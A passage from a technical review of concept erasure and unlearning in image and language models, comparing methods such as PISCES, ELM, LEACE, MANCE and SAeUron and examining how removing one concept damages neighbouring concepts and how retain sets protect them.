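To explain why erasure harms related concepts, Wang and colleagues describe each concept by the activations it produces. At a fixed layer and a fixed step of the noise removal, every prompt gives one activation vector. A concept's activation region is the set of vectors from all prompts whose pictures show it. The researchers enlarge each region to include every point within a radius ρ, and define the overlap coefficient of a target as

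κ = volume that the target's region shares with other concepts' regions / volume of the target's region

κ is 0 if the target shares none of its region and 1 if it shares all of it. No one can calculate these volumes directly, so the researchers estimate κ from 50 prompts per concept. They choose the target's neighbors from ten candidates by comparing average activations. The estimate is the share of the target's 50 activations that lie close to at least one activation of a neighbor, where "close" means within the median distance between the target's own activations. This gives 0.27 for castles, 0.81 for horses and 0.89 for dogs.

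The theorem relates κ to two other quantities. The first, ε, is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target after erasure. The second, γ, is the preservation error, a limit on how far erasure moves the activations for prompts about other concepts, on average. The theorem rests on two stated assumptions:

- When an activation moves by a distance d, the probability that the picture shows a given concept changes by at most L · d, where L is a constant.
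- An erasure that achieves ε moves every activation in the target's region by at least some distance Δ.

From these, Wang and colleagues derive the bound

γ ≥ κ · (1 − ε) / L

The proof has three steps:

1. Before erasure, a prompt in the horse region produces a horse with probability 1, and afterward with probability ε at most. By the first assumption, its activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε) / L.
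2. Other concepts share a fraction κ of the horse region, and prompts for those concepts that land there must move just as far.
3. If a share κ of all prompts for other concepts land there, the average distance is at least κ · (1 − ε) / L.

In hundreds of comparisons between prompts, no change in probability exceeded 0.174 times the distance between the activations, so L can be 0.174. If erasing horses leaves no prompt with more than a 5 percent chance of producing one, activations for horse prompts must move by at least 0.95 / 0.174 = 5.46. The six measured methods moved them by about 6 to 16, which is consistent with this minimum. With κ at 0.81, activations for other concepts must move by an average of at least 0.81 × 5.46 = 4.42. For erasing castles, with κ at 0.27, the minimum average is only 1.47. If the developer accepts a 50 percent chance of a horse, the minimum average for erasing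 horses falls to 2.33.

### Gaps in the proof

The third step needs an extra assumption, which Wang and colleagues call mass-volume regularity and state only in the full proof. κ is the share of the target's region that overlaps with other concepts, whereas γ concerns an average over prompts for those other concepts. To connect them, the researchers assume that at least a share κ of those prompts land in the overlap. They write that this holds if prompts are spread roughly evenly over each concept's region, but an even spread gives a different share. Suppose the target is "horse", and its region has a volume of 10, of which 8 overlaps with other concepts. Suppose also that the regions of all other concepts have a combined volume of 1,000. κ is then 0.8, but only 0.8 percent of evenly spread prompts for other concepts land in the overlap. The lower limit on the average would be a hundredth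 of the one in the theorem.

The measurements suggest this matters in practice. When STEREO erased horses, it moved activations by about 9.0 for ponies, donkeys and deer but by only 2.1 for castles and cars. The average over the two groups is 4.42 only if about a third of the prompts are for the related animals. The theorem weights every other concept equally, including unrelated ones such as teapots and violins.

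The second step also has a gap. A prompt for a donkey normally produces no horse, so an erasure can succeed without moving its activation. The researchers argue that the full minimum distance applies to everything within the radius ρ of the horse region, because movement varies continuously. But at a distance ρ from a horse prompt, the first assumption guarantees movement of only (1 − ε) / L − ρ. The minimum falls to zero for a prompt that never produces a horse, because under the same assumption such a prompt is at least 1 / L away from any prompt that always does. The two stated assumptions therefore require movement only for prompts that already produce horses some of the time, such as prompts for mares.

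Activations can also move without spoiling the picture. The first assumption limits how much a given movement can change a picture, but sets no minimum. When ESD erased castles, activations for related buildings such as palaces and cathedrals moved by an average of 128.4, and the model kept 83.0 percent of its accuracy on them. With STEREO they moved by only 75.9, but the model kept just 32.0 percent. (These distances come from a different layer and calculation, so they aren't comparable with 4.42.)

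The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect a tradeoff between erasing a concept thoroughly and preserving pictures of related things, but it doesn't prove that thorough erasure must ruin those pictures. Evidence that the tradeoff exists has to come from experiments.

### Thirteen methods and ten targets

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on castles, cats, horses, bears and dogs. A classifier gave each picture one of 65 labels. Erasure is the share of direct prompts that no longer produce the target, and the other two columns compare accuracy with the original model's. These are the averages for six of the methods:

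| Method | Erasure | Accuracy kept on neighbors | Accuracy kept on unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| STEREO | 98.5% | 18.0% | 70.8% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |

(The paper's summary gives 99.8 percent for STEREO's erasure, but its results for the five targets average 98.5.)

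No method averaged both above 90 percent on erasure and above 80 percent on neighboring concepts. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons most closely associated with the target, missed by less than four points. Since the thresholds are arbitrary, a safer conclusion is that the methods differ greatly in how much they damage neighboring concepts. At almost the same level of erasure, AdvUnlearn preserved four times as much accuracy on neighbors as STEREO.

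SEOT leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the text encoder's vectors for each prompt. It preserved neighbors well, but 24.5 percent of indirect prompts still produced the target, compared with 58.7 percent in the original model and 3.5 percent after STEREO. SLD also works during generation but intervenes much more strongly. With SLD, 0.5 percent of indirect prompts produced the target, and the model kept 58.8 percent of its accuracy on neighbors. The strength of the intervention therefore seems to matter more than whether it changes the weights.

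If overlap causes the damage, targets with a higher κ should do more harm when a method erases them equally well. The table gives the accuracy kept on neighbors for three methods:

| Target | Estimated κ | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6% | 72.4% | 87.4% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7% | 71.4% | 81.1% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8% | 67.4% | 58.0% |
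| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8% | 63.1% | 93.5% |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO both fit the prediction, and their results can be compared fairly across targets because each erased at least 93 percent of every target. ESD doesn't fit, but it erased anywhere from 66 percent (cats) to 94.5 percent (bears) of a target, and it did the most harm where it erased the most.

Four of these five targets have nearly the same κ, so the trend depends heavily on castles. The researchers therefore added snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars, whose estimated κ ranges from 0.37 to 0.83, and tested four methods on them. Average accuracy on neighbors fell steadily as κ rose, but only from 65.0 to 58.8 percent. Weaker erasure may have hidden part of the effect, since ESD removed 97.9 percent of snakes but only 60.5 percent of cars, which had the highest κ of the five.

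A few methods passed both thresholds on single targets. SEOT scored 98.0 percent on erasure and 98.2 percent on neighbors for castles, AdvUnlearn also passed for castles, and ESD passed for snakes. In the results reported by target, no method passed on a target with an estimated κ of 0.52 or more, although ESD came within a point of passing for fish. The paper breaks down results by target for only seven of the thirteen methods, so one of the other six may have passed on an animal. UCE may have, because its scores varied widely between targets.

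Wang and colleagues suggest that developers estimate κ before an erasure to see how much damage to expect. The estimate needs only the original model, but it depends on the step at which they measure it. For castles, it is 0.27 halfway through the 50 steps of noise removal but 0.77 at step 10, the same as the midpoint estimate for cats. The ranking of targets is more stable, so κ seems better suited to comparing targets than to predicting how much damage erasing one of them will cause.

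### Is a beagle a neighbor of a dog?

The scores for neighbors assume that the neighbors should have stayed. The five neighbors of "dog" are puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, and all of them are dogs. If a developer asks a model to forget dogs and it still draws labradors, most people would say that the erasure had failed. By that standard, STEREO's score of 1.8 percent is close to perfect. (It did real damage as well, since the model lost about a third of its accuracy on unrelated concepts.)

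EraseBench treats the same animals in the opposite way. It lists puppies and beagles as other names for the target, which should disappear with it, and tests whether wolves, foxes and jackals are preserved. In Saha and colleagues' hierarchy, removing the target should likewise remove everything below it.

The same problem affects most of the other targets. Every neighbor of "snake", "fish", "tree" and "car" is a kind of the target itself. The neighbors of "horse" include mares, stallions, foals and ponies, but also donkeys, zebras and mules. Mares alone cover 0.78 of the horse's activations, while donkeys cover 0.41, zebras 0.30 and mules 0.22. If mares, stallions, foals and ponies should also be removed, κ should measure only the overlap with donkeys, zebras and mules. It could then be as low as 0.41, which would lower the limit in the earlier calculation from 4.42 to 2.24.

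Cats provide a better test, because four of their five neighbors are other species (lynxes, leopards, tigers and cheetahs) and only the fifth, kittens, are cats themselves. AdvUnlearn erased every cat and kept 72.4 percent of the accuracy on neighbors, but this average doesn't show where the loss occurred. The model may have become worse at drawing all five, or mostly at drawing kittens and one other species. A developer needs a separate score for each neighbor, and has to decide beforehand which of them belong to the target.

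This decision also affects whether clean removal looks possible. Much of the overlap that Wang and colleagues measured for dogs is with concepts that are themselves dogs, and a developer who wants to remove all dogs has no reason to preserve those. The conflict arises with concepts such as donkeys and tigers, which share activations with dogs but aren't dogs. AdvUnlearn's results on cats and castles suggest that a developer can keep most of these other concepts, though not all, while removing nearly all of the target.

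### Other image models

The same pattern appears in SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Wang and colleagues used ESD to erase three targets from it, and accuracy on neighbors again fell as κ rose:

| Target | Estimated κ in SDXL | Erasure | Accuracy kept on neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.65 | 99% | 90.9% |
| Castle | 0.72 | 91% | 85.0% |
| Dog | 0.92 | 77% | 77.1% |

Erasing dogs caused the most damage even though ESD erased them least, so stronger erasure can't explain the order of damage. But κ values aren't comparable between models. The κ estimate for castles is more than twice as high in SDXL as in Stable Diffusion 1.4, yet ESD preserved about the same share of accuracy on their neighbors in both. The cat result also passes both thresholds, with a κ of 0.65.

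FLUX, which processes text and image together and has no comparable cross-attention layer, did much worse. ESD removed 78 to 85 percent of dogs, cats and castles, but the model kept only 36 to 41 percent of its accuracy on their neighbors. It kept at least 95 percent on unrelated concepts, so the damage was concentrated near the targets. Wang and colleagues couldn't test whether κ explains this pattern, because their substitute measure gave values near 1 even for airplanes and teapots.

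Some of the overlap may originate in the text encoder. In SDXL's encoder, nine of ten concepts had an estimated κ of 1. In FLUX's encoder, none of the five main targets overlapped with its neighbors, but erasing the targets from FLUX still badly damaged those neighbors. Evidently, even when an encoder represents two words separately, a developer may not be able to remove the images of one concept without damaging those of the other.

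### What carries over to language models

Wang and colleagues suggest that language models may have a similar tradeoff, but their theorem and experiments don't cover language models. The theorem requires one activation vector per prompt and a test of whether the result shows the target, whereas a language model produces new activations for every word of an answer. To apply the theorem to Ilse Corran, someone would have to choose which activations represent her and decide whether an answer about "the mayor" counts as showing her. They would then have to recheck both assumptions and the one about where prompts land.

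Wybitul and colleagues provide the closest evidence for language models, and it supports the direction of the effect more than it supports the formula. They measured how far apart two sets of activations are, not what share of one region lies inside another. Damage also didn't rise in proportion to the mixing of subjects. With weighted gradient ascent, their six models split into a high-damage group and a low-damage group. With RMU, a model from the less separated group did about as well as the most separated ones.

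Language models also have a form of leakage that κ doesn't measure. If Corran's activation region overlapped with no one else's, κ would be 0, and under the theorem a developer could remove her without affecting any other concept. But users could still identify her from supporting facts that the model kept, however far apart the model stores them.

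## Can features inside the model show where a concept ends?

Most of the methods so far start from a list of facts, questions or documents about the target, and such lists are rarely complete. Some researchers instead look inside the model for whatever encodes a concept such as "Harry Potter" and remove it. If a few identifiable features encode the concept, they might also show where Harry Potter ends and other fantasy novels begin.

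Single neurons rarely help, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and many neurons may share one concept. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, like the one with which Rathi and Radford labeled medical tokens. These small networks translate an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations m, and then back again:

x ≈ m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + … + mₖwₖ

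Each w is a fixed direction, and its m is how strongly x expresses that direction. Training rewards a close reconstruction but allows only a few values of m to be nonzero. As a result, many of the directions come to represent something recognizable, such as golf. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so someone has to work out afterward what each feature represents.

### Editing weights one feature at a time

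PISCES, a method introduced by Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, uses these features to edit a model's weights. It works on the MLP layers, which seem to store much of a language model's factual knowledge. The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum:

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

The vectors v are part of the layer's weights, and the input determines the amounts a. Because the output is made up of these vectors, an autoencoder trained on the outputs can break down the vectors too. To erase the culture of Greece, for example, PISCES goes through five steps:

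1. A researcher picks two to five typical words, here "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens". A program adds variants and words that the model represents similarly, such as "Athenian" and "Griechenland".
2. The program calculates which words each feature promotes or suppresses most, and keeps features with enough words from the list. The researcher then discards any that look too broad. A feature for "Greek", "Greece" and "grecque" stayed, while one for "Greece", "Italians", "Spaniards" and "Egyptians" went. The program also drops features whose removal clearly harms general knowledge.
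3. The autoencoder breaks down every weight vector, which shows how strongly each one expresses the chosen features.
4. Where a vector expresses a feature strongly enough, PISCES replaces that feature's activation with one that pushes the other way.
5. The autoencoder turns the edited activations back into a weight vector, which replaces the original in the model.

PISCES uses a threshold τ between 0 and 1 to decide which weight vectors express a feature strongly enough to edit. If m̂ is the feature's highest activation in any weight vector, PISCES edits every vector in which the activation is at least τ · m̂. Suppose the feature's activations in four vectors are 10, 8, 5 and 3. With τ at 0.75, PISCES edits the first two. At 0.4 it edits the first three, and at 0.2 it edits all four.

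A lower threshold catches weaker traces of the concept but also changes more vectors that mainly serve other purposes. The autoencoder reconstructs vectors imperfectly, so every rebuilt vector has a small error in addition to the intended edit, and these errors add up. The word list and the researcher's inspection determine which features count as Greek culture, and the threshold controls only how widely PISCES removes them.

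### How precise was the removal?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, guns and uranium. They asked 50 questions about each concept and further questions about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* and Marvel for Harry Potter. They compared PISCES with four other methods: MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which edit facts; RMU, which came from the work on hazardous knowledge; and ELM, which trains a model to avoid text about a concept.

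They also ran a relearning test. They trained each edited model on texts about the erased concept, after filtering out sentences that answered the test questions. If the model's answers improve anyway, the knowledge was probably still in the weights. These are the results for Gemma-2-2b-it, a model with 2 billion parameters, as percentages of its original scores:

| Method | Target | Similar subjects | General knowledge (MMLU) | Target after relearning |
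|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |

PISCES removed about as much of the target concept as ELM and MEMIT did, but it did far less damage to similar subjects. Its lead over RMU on similar subjects is less certain because each score has a margin of error of about five points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods were nearly equal: PISCES scored 7.7 percent on the target and 87.6 percent on similar subjects, while RMU scored 8.3 and 86.7 percent. They differed most clearly after relearning, when PISCES had 65.4 percent of the original accuracy on the target and RMU had 93.2 percent.

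Even after PISCES, more than half of the original accuracy on the target came back. Some of the knowledge may be in the attention layers, which PISCES doesn't edit.

The averages also hide large differences between concepts. The researchers judged whether each selected feature really stood for the target, and on Gemma the answer varied a lot:

| Concept | Features selected | Features that matched the target | Target | Similar subjects | General knowledge |
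|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf | 9 | All | 3.8% | 85.3% | 100% |
| Harry Potter | 5 | All | 4.5% | 78.5% | 97.3% |
| Guns | 17 | All | 8.0% | 64.5% | 84.9% |
| Uranium | 7 | None | 36.8% | 91.8% | 100% |

The features selected for uranium stood for "nuclear", with words such as "nuke", "radioactive" and "isotope". The autoencoder had apparently not learned a separate feature for uranium, or the search had missed it. Across the 11 concepts, removal worked better when the features matched the target. But a good match didn't guarantee that removal would leave similar subjects intact. All 17 features for guns got the highest marks for matching the concept and expressing it clearly, yet removing them reduced the model's accuracy on similar subjects by a third.

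Ilse Corran would probably be harder to isolate with features than uranium. An autoencoder trained on general text is unlikely to have a feature for the mayor of one small town, so the closest features might represent mayors or local politics. A developer would then have to choose between damaging the model's knowledge of every other mayor and failing to remove Corran.

Some of the edited model's answers also suggest that it confused the erased concept with a neighboring one. When asked which area of a golf course contains the cup, the model with golf erased answered that on a pool table the ball goes into the pocket. When asked for Ireland's best-selling rock band, the model with Ireland erased named the Beatles as the best-selling band in the UK.

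### Letting the model judge what belongs

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) doesn't require anyone to find features. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2025) use the language model itself to classify whether text belongs to the unwanted concept, then train a small update to the weights that makes such text less likely. This could be an advantage for people like Corran, because if the model classifies an account of the ferry affair as being about her even when it leaves out her name, ELM might suppress that account too.

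In tests on biosecurity, computer security and literature, Gandikota and colleagues found that erased models did little better than guessing on the target, while their scores on unrelated benchmarks held up. In the comparison with PISCES, ELM also largely preserved unrelated knowledge, keeping 89.3 percent of general knowledge on Gemma and 98.2 percent on Llama, but it kept only 53.9 and 71.1 percent on similar subjects. The scores alone don't show whether the model classified much of the neighboring material as part of the concept, or whether training also affected material that it had classified correctly.

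### What linear erasure guarantees

A developer can also define a concept by labeling examples. In LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, the developer collects activations from texts with and without some property, such as biographies of women and of men. LEACE then calculates a linear change to the activations that gives both groups the same average:

average of x′ for women = average of x′ for men

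A linear predictor computes a score w · x′ + b, where x′ is an activation after the change. If the two groups have the same average activation, they also have the same average score, whatever w is. LEACE guarantees that no linear predictor can do better, on the usual training losses, than one that ignores the activations. It makes the smallest linear change that achieves this.

The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear predictors. If one group forms a tight cluster and the other a ring around it, the two can have the same average, but a nonlinear predictor could easily tell them apart. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured this with 13 language models and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). After LEACE, a small neural network could still predict the label about 19 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most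 common label would.

LEACE also doesn't guarantee that other attributes stay intact. If women make up a larger share of the nurses than of the surgeons in the biographies, making the average activations for women and men equal will also move the activations for nurses and surgeons. This is the smallest overall change that makes the averages equal, but it can still alter something the developer wants to keep.

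In Avitan and colleagues' tests, this side effect was usually small. They checked one other attribute for each concept, such as profession when removing gender, and accuracy on it fell by no more than one point in 38 of 39 combinations of model and concept. However, they trained a new predictor on the changed activations for this check. A language model's later layers are not retrained in this way, so the model's performance could fall more than the predictor's did.

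### Staying among natural activations

Nonlinear methods can remove more than LEACE, but they may push activations into regions that no ordinary text would produce. Avitan and colleagues suggest that this is what damages other information. They assume that activations from natural text lie on a manifold, a curved region with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that an edit does less harm if it stays there. Their method, MANCE, edits each activation over many rounds:

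1. It trains a nonlinear probe to predict the concept and finds the direction in which the prediction changes fastest.
2. It finds the nearest activations from unedited text and the main directions in which they vary.
3. It keeps only the part of the first direction that lies along these natural variations, and gives more weight to directions in which the neighbors vary more.
4. It removes some of the activation's component along the resulting direction u.

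The last step is

x′ = x − λ⟨x, u⟩u

where λ is small enough to keep the move within a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbors. Every eight rounds, MANCE trains a new probe, which may find traces of the concept that the old one missed.

Adding MANCE to LEACE reduced leakage from 19.1 points to 1.5, while accuracy on the other attribute still fell by at most one point in 38 of the 39 combinations. A version without the restriction to natural directions left 6 to 10 points of leakage and often did more damage than the limits allowed. That version also used the same λ for every activation, so the restriction may not explain the whole difference.

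MANCE still had difficulty removing a concept while preserving attributes correlated with it. Its strongest version removed gender completely from 3 of the 13 models when accuracy on profession could fall by one point, and from 12 when it could fall by five. In photographs of faces, the researchers tried to remove each of 40 attributes without losing more than one point of accuracy on five others. MANCE succeeded for 39 attributes when the five others were the least correlated with the target, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated.

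Natural data may limit the method. If nearly everyone who wears lipstick in the photographs is a woman, the natural directions that change gender will mostly change lipstick too. Staying among natural activations can keep traits separate if they vary independently in the data, but it can't separate traits that don't.

### Opposite ends of one direction

Some concepts share a direction completely. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a small autoencoder that compresses 16 features into four numbers. In one arrangement, features A and B pointed in exactly opposite directions. LEACE hid B from the output, but the error in reconstructing A roughly doubled, from 0.0203 to 0.0440.

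They also prove how much it costs to separate two features that nearly share a direction. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between A and B. Any linear edit that removes B's direction and leaves A's unchanged must stretch some activations by a factor of at least

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

The factor is about 1.15 when ρ is 0.5, 2.3 when it is 0.9, and 7.1 when it is 0.99. If A and B lie on the same line, no such edit exists. Large factors are a problem because the edit can also magnify errors and unrelated information. Unlike the theorem on overlapping image concepts, this result needs no assumption about how prompts are distributed, but it applies only to linear edits.

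A nonlinear output can suppress B without harming A. The output for B is max(0, s + b), where s is a score computed from the four numbers and b is a constant. Samanta and colleagues trained the model to suppress its output for B, and in most cases s + b fell below zero, so the output was zero. Restoring only the old value of b raised detection of B from 0.505 to 0.815 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so s could still be used to detect B fairly well.

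When training could also change how the model encoded its inputs, restoring b no longer worked. A linear probe scored 0.511, barely above chance, but a more flexible predictor still scored 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. A developer who tested only with linear probes would have concluded that B was gone. The remaining trace was so faint that a little added noise hid it. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models behave the same way, but the results after relearning with PISCES suggest that real models can also retain hidden knowledge.

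In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) found a similar conflict between colors. They trained a small autoencoder to compress colors into four numbers and tied red to the first number, using labels on only about 83 of 96,064 training examples. The table shows how much the reconstruction error rose when they tried to remove red in different ways. For comparison, replacing red with a random color would give an error of about 0.33.

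| Color | Suppressing red during use | Deleting red's dimension | Deleting it after reserving it for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Purple | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Cyan is the opposite of red, and the model had evidently placed it at the other end of the same dimension, so deleting that dimension removed both colors. Suppression spared cyan, presumably because it acted only on activations that pointed toward red. For the last column, Fraser and Wielopolski trained a second model, with five dimensions, and pushed all the other colors out of the first dimension during training. Deleting that dimension therefore removed only red.

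### Cats and dogs

Image models show how hard it is to get one feature per concept. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Stable Diffusion, with test sets of 50 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. They score each feature for a concept by

(its share of all feature activation when the concept is present) − (its share when the concept is absent)

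SAeUron then reverses the features with the highest scores while the model generates an image. A percentile threshold determines how many features it reverses. Out of 20,480 features, the strictest setting selects one, and the settings chosen for objects select about two on average.

SAeUron separated styles well, removing 96.8 percent of the target styles while the model kept 98.7 percent accuracy on others. But when the autoencoder was trained on only half of the styles, SAeUron removed just 51 percent of those left out. If the autoencoder has no feature for a concept, the highest-scoring feature may represent something else.

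Objects were harder, and cats and dogs sometimes shared their most active feature. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, tried to prevent such sharing by giving the autoencoder labels during training, so that each concept would have its own feature. The last column of the table counts the steps of image generation at which cats and dogs still had the same top feature:

| Version | Target objects removed | Accuracy on other objects | Accuracy on styles | Steps with a shared cat–dog feature |
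|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 10 |
| SAEmnesia, main version | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 10 |
| Variant with labels competing across all features | 94.6% | 87.4% | 57.7% | 0 |
| Variant with labels applied only to the most active features | 66.9% | 96.8% | 93.0% | 0 |

The main version removed objects more precisely than SAeUron, but cats and dogs overlapped just as often. Both variants in the last two rows separated cats from dogs, but one badly damaged styles and the other failed to remove a third of the targets. Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar concepts still interfere with each other. Their training discourages overlap between objects and styles, but not between one object and another.

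### Found or imposed?

The features reflect something real in the models. The language model's autoencoder learned features for golf without being given a label for it, and removing those features took away most of the model's knowledge of golf and little else. A feature can therefore show where a concept is most strongly encoded.

The researcher mostly decides where the concept ends. With PISCES, someone chooses the words and inspects the features. For each concept, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried 100 combinations of threshold and strength and kept the one that best balanced forgetting the target against preserving everything else, as measured on a separate set of questions. Another language model had written those questions, some about the target and some about similar subjects. If questions about other fantasy novels had counted as part of "Harry Potter", the best settings might well have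 been wider. In LEACE and SAEmnesia, the labels set the boundary, and Fraser and Wielopolski's concept of red has a clear boundary because they built it in.

Features also don't show which supporting facts would let someone infer the target. The sentence "Orme's wife is the mayor" may activate features for marriage and public office but no feature for Corran. None of these studies tested whether people could infer the target from what remained.

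Features may therefore be more useful for extending a developer's lists than for replacing them. DUMIC already reads the model's internal activations to find supporting paths that don't show up in the model's answers. A developer could similarly use features to find other concepts to test, such as cyan when the target is red, but would still have to decide whether to remove or keep each one.

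## Which nearby concepts need active protection during removal?

Removing a model's knowledge of Ilse Corran can also damage its knowledge of the county's other mayors, so a developer who wants to keep that knowledge has to protect it. Developers usually do this with a retain set, a list of examples of what the model should keep. Training then favors weight changes that weaken the model's knowledge of Corran without weakening its knowledge of the listed examples. Unlisted facts benefit only if they share enough parameters with listed ones.

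### What general text leaves unprotected

General text is the easiest retain set to collect. Dahal and colleagues incidentally tested how well it protects neighboring facts when they ran NEDS on RWKU, a benchmark of 200 famous people. Their retain set contained only general tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and fluency, instead of the usual facts close to the target. The score for neighboring facts fell from 90.7 to 57.7, while the scores for factuality and fluency barely changed. Four other methods kept neighbor scores of 81.9 to 86.7 but removed less of the target.

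As with knowledge holes, general scores don't reveal this kind of loss. Xu and colleagues compared 15 versions of removal methods on RWKU with Llama 3 8B. General knowledge scores stayed between 62.7 and 63.6 percent, compared with 63.3 before removal. Neighbor scores fell from 87.6 to between 61.4 and 81.4.

Even knowledge that survives in ordinary tests can fail when a question comes up near the removed subject. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, removed hazardous knowledge and then asked harmless questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test, with an example from the removed subject placed in front:

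| Method | MMLU alone | MMLU after an example from the removed subject |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 57.5% | 24.6% |
| RA² | 56.6% | 43.0% |

Guessing scores 25 percent, so the first two models performed close to chance. Some of the drop may come from the distraction of an extra question, which could affect an untouched model too. But in one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the green pigment in plants, then produced gibberish when the same question followed a preface about biosecurity.

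RMU pushes activations for hazardous text in a random direction, while RA² moves them toward nearby activations from retained text so that later layers still receive input they can process. RA² uses general encyclopedia text as its retain set, which suggests that a better forget loss can partly make up for the protection such text fails to provide.

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) found that retained examples that resemble the forget set in meaning preserved retained answers better than examples typical of the retained data as a whole. The paper's explanation is that typical examples may protect broad usefulness but carry little information about where the target ends and its neighbors begin.

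### The same question about someone else

A neighbor can be a relative, a colleague or something less obvious. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested three kinds. They removed ten famous people from Llama 3 8B with 150 questions, then measured the damage on three other sets:

- 182 questions about people linked to the targets on Wikipedia, such as Emma Watson for J. K. Rowling
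- 150 questions about people in the same professions, such as Mark Twain
- 212 questions with the same form as questions in the forget set, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?" when the forget set asks when Rowling was born

To compare forms, they replaced names, dates, organizations and titles with a placeholder and computed

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one question into the other) / (length of the longer question)

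Questions had the same form if they scored at least 0.75. The questions in the other two sets scored at most 0.4 against the forget set. Chang and Lee also adjusted each removal method so that all of them forgot the targets about equally well. The table shows how much of the original score, an average of four measures of answer quality, the model lost:

| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Same form |
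|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO (training to prefer a refusal to the old answer) | 76% | 70% | 82% |

With every method, performance fell most on questions of the same form, and it fell even more when those questions also concerned a linked person or someone in the same profession. Performance was about equally poor on questions about linked people and questions about people in the same profession.

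The paper says that questions of the same form also lost more on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, but the scores in its appendix show the reverse for three of the four methods and a tie for NPO. With gradient ascent, for example, questions of the same form lost 35 percent and questions about other authors lost 42 percent. Either the columns are mislabeled or the effect didn't carry over to TOFU.

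### Form, relation or closeness?

Chang and Lee conclude that sentence form matters more than links between people or professions. But replacing the name in a question doesn't change the relation it asks about. "When was Nelson Mandela born?" is worded like the question about Rowling and also asks for the same kind of fact, so either similarity could explain the damage.

Their paraphrase test suggests that the damage spreads through the shared relation, not just through similar wording. They reworded each question in three ways, and the same-form group still lost 2 to 9 points more than questions of different form. If wording alone caused the damage, rewording should have removed most of the gap. The shortcut in FaithUn also involves a relation, since the model becomes less likely to answer "U.S.A." to any question about citizenship.

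*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) provides independent evidence that form matters. Unlearned models recovered forgotten answers after further training on harmless text, and recovery was strongest when the text resembled the forgotten questions in form, whether measured by edits, word-class templates or grammatical structure. This finding concerns the return of the target, not damage to neighbors. Same-form questions may be good protection during removal, but training on them afterward could bring the target back.

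This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that damage fades with distance in meaning or representation. Su and colleagues measured the damage on encyclopedia passages, which have no question form to vary. Xu and colleagues measured distance between activations, which depend on the whole question. "When was Nelson Mandela born?" could therefore lie close to "When was J. K. Rowling born?" inside the model even though the two people have little connection. Chang and Lee didn't measure this distance, but they found that during gradient ascent on one group of same-form questions, gradients grew faster for other questions of that form than for questions of a different form. However, they measured only the size of the gradients, not their direction, which is needed to show whether the questions depend on the same parameters.

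One of their results is harder to explain by closeness in topic. After gradient ascent on facts about people, scores on questions of the same form fell 51 percent for other people and 79 to 84 percent for companies, products, creative works and fictional characters. (The paper lists identical scores in these four categories for NPO, so it may contain a copying error.) The model knew the nonhuman subjects less well to begin with, which may have made that knowledge easier to lose.

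For Corran, a cautious reading is that the retain set needs questions about the same relations as the forget set. If the forget set includes questions about who the mayor of Wexmouth is and whom Daniel Orme married, the retain set should include questions about mayors of other towns and marriages of other novelists, including ones with no link to Wexmouth.

### Does protecting one group help the others?

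Chang and Lee next used each of their three groups as the retain set and tested the model on all three. This table gives the share of the original score that the model kept, averaged over the four methods, with ordinary training on the retain set:

| Retain set | Linked people | Same profession | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 43% | 34% |
| Linked people | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| Same profession | 43% | 45% | 38% |
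| Same form | 46% | 50% | 53% |

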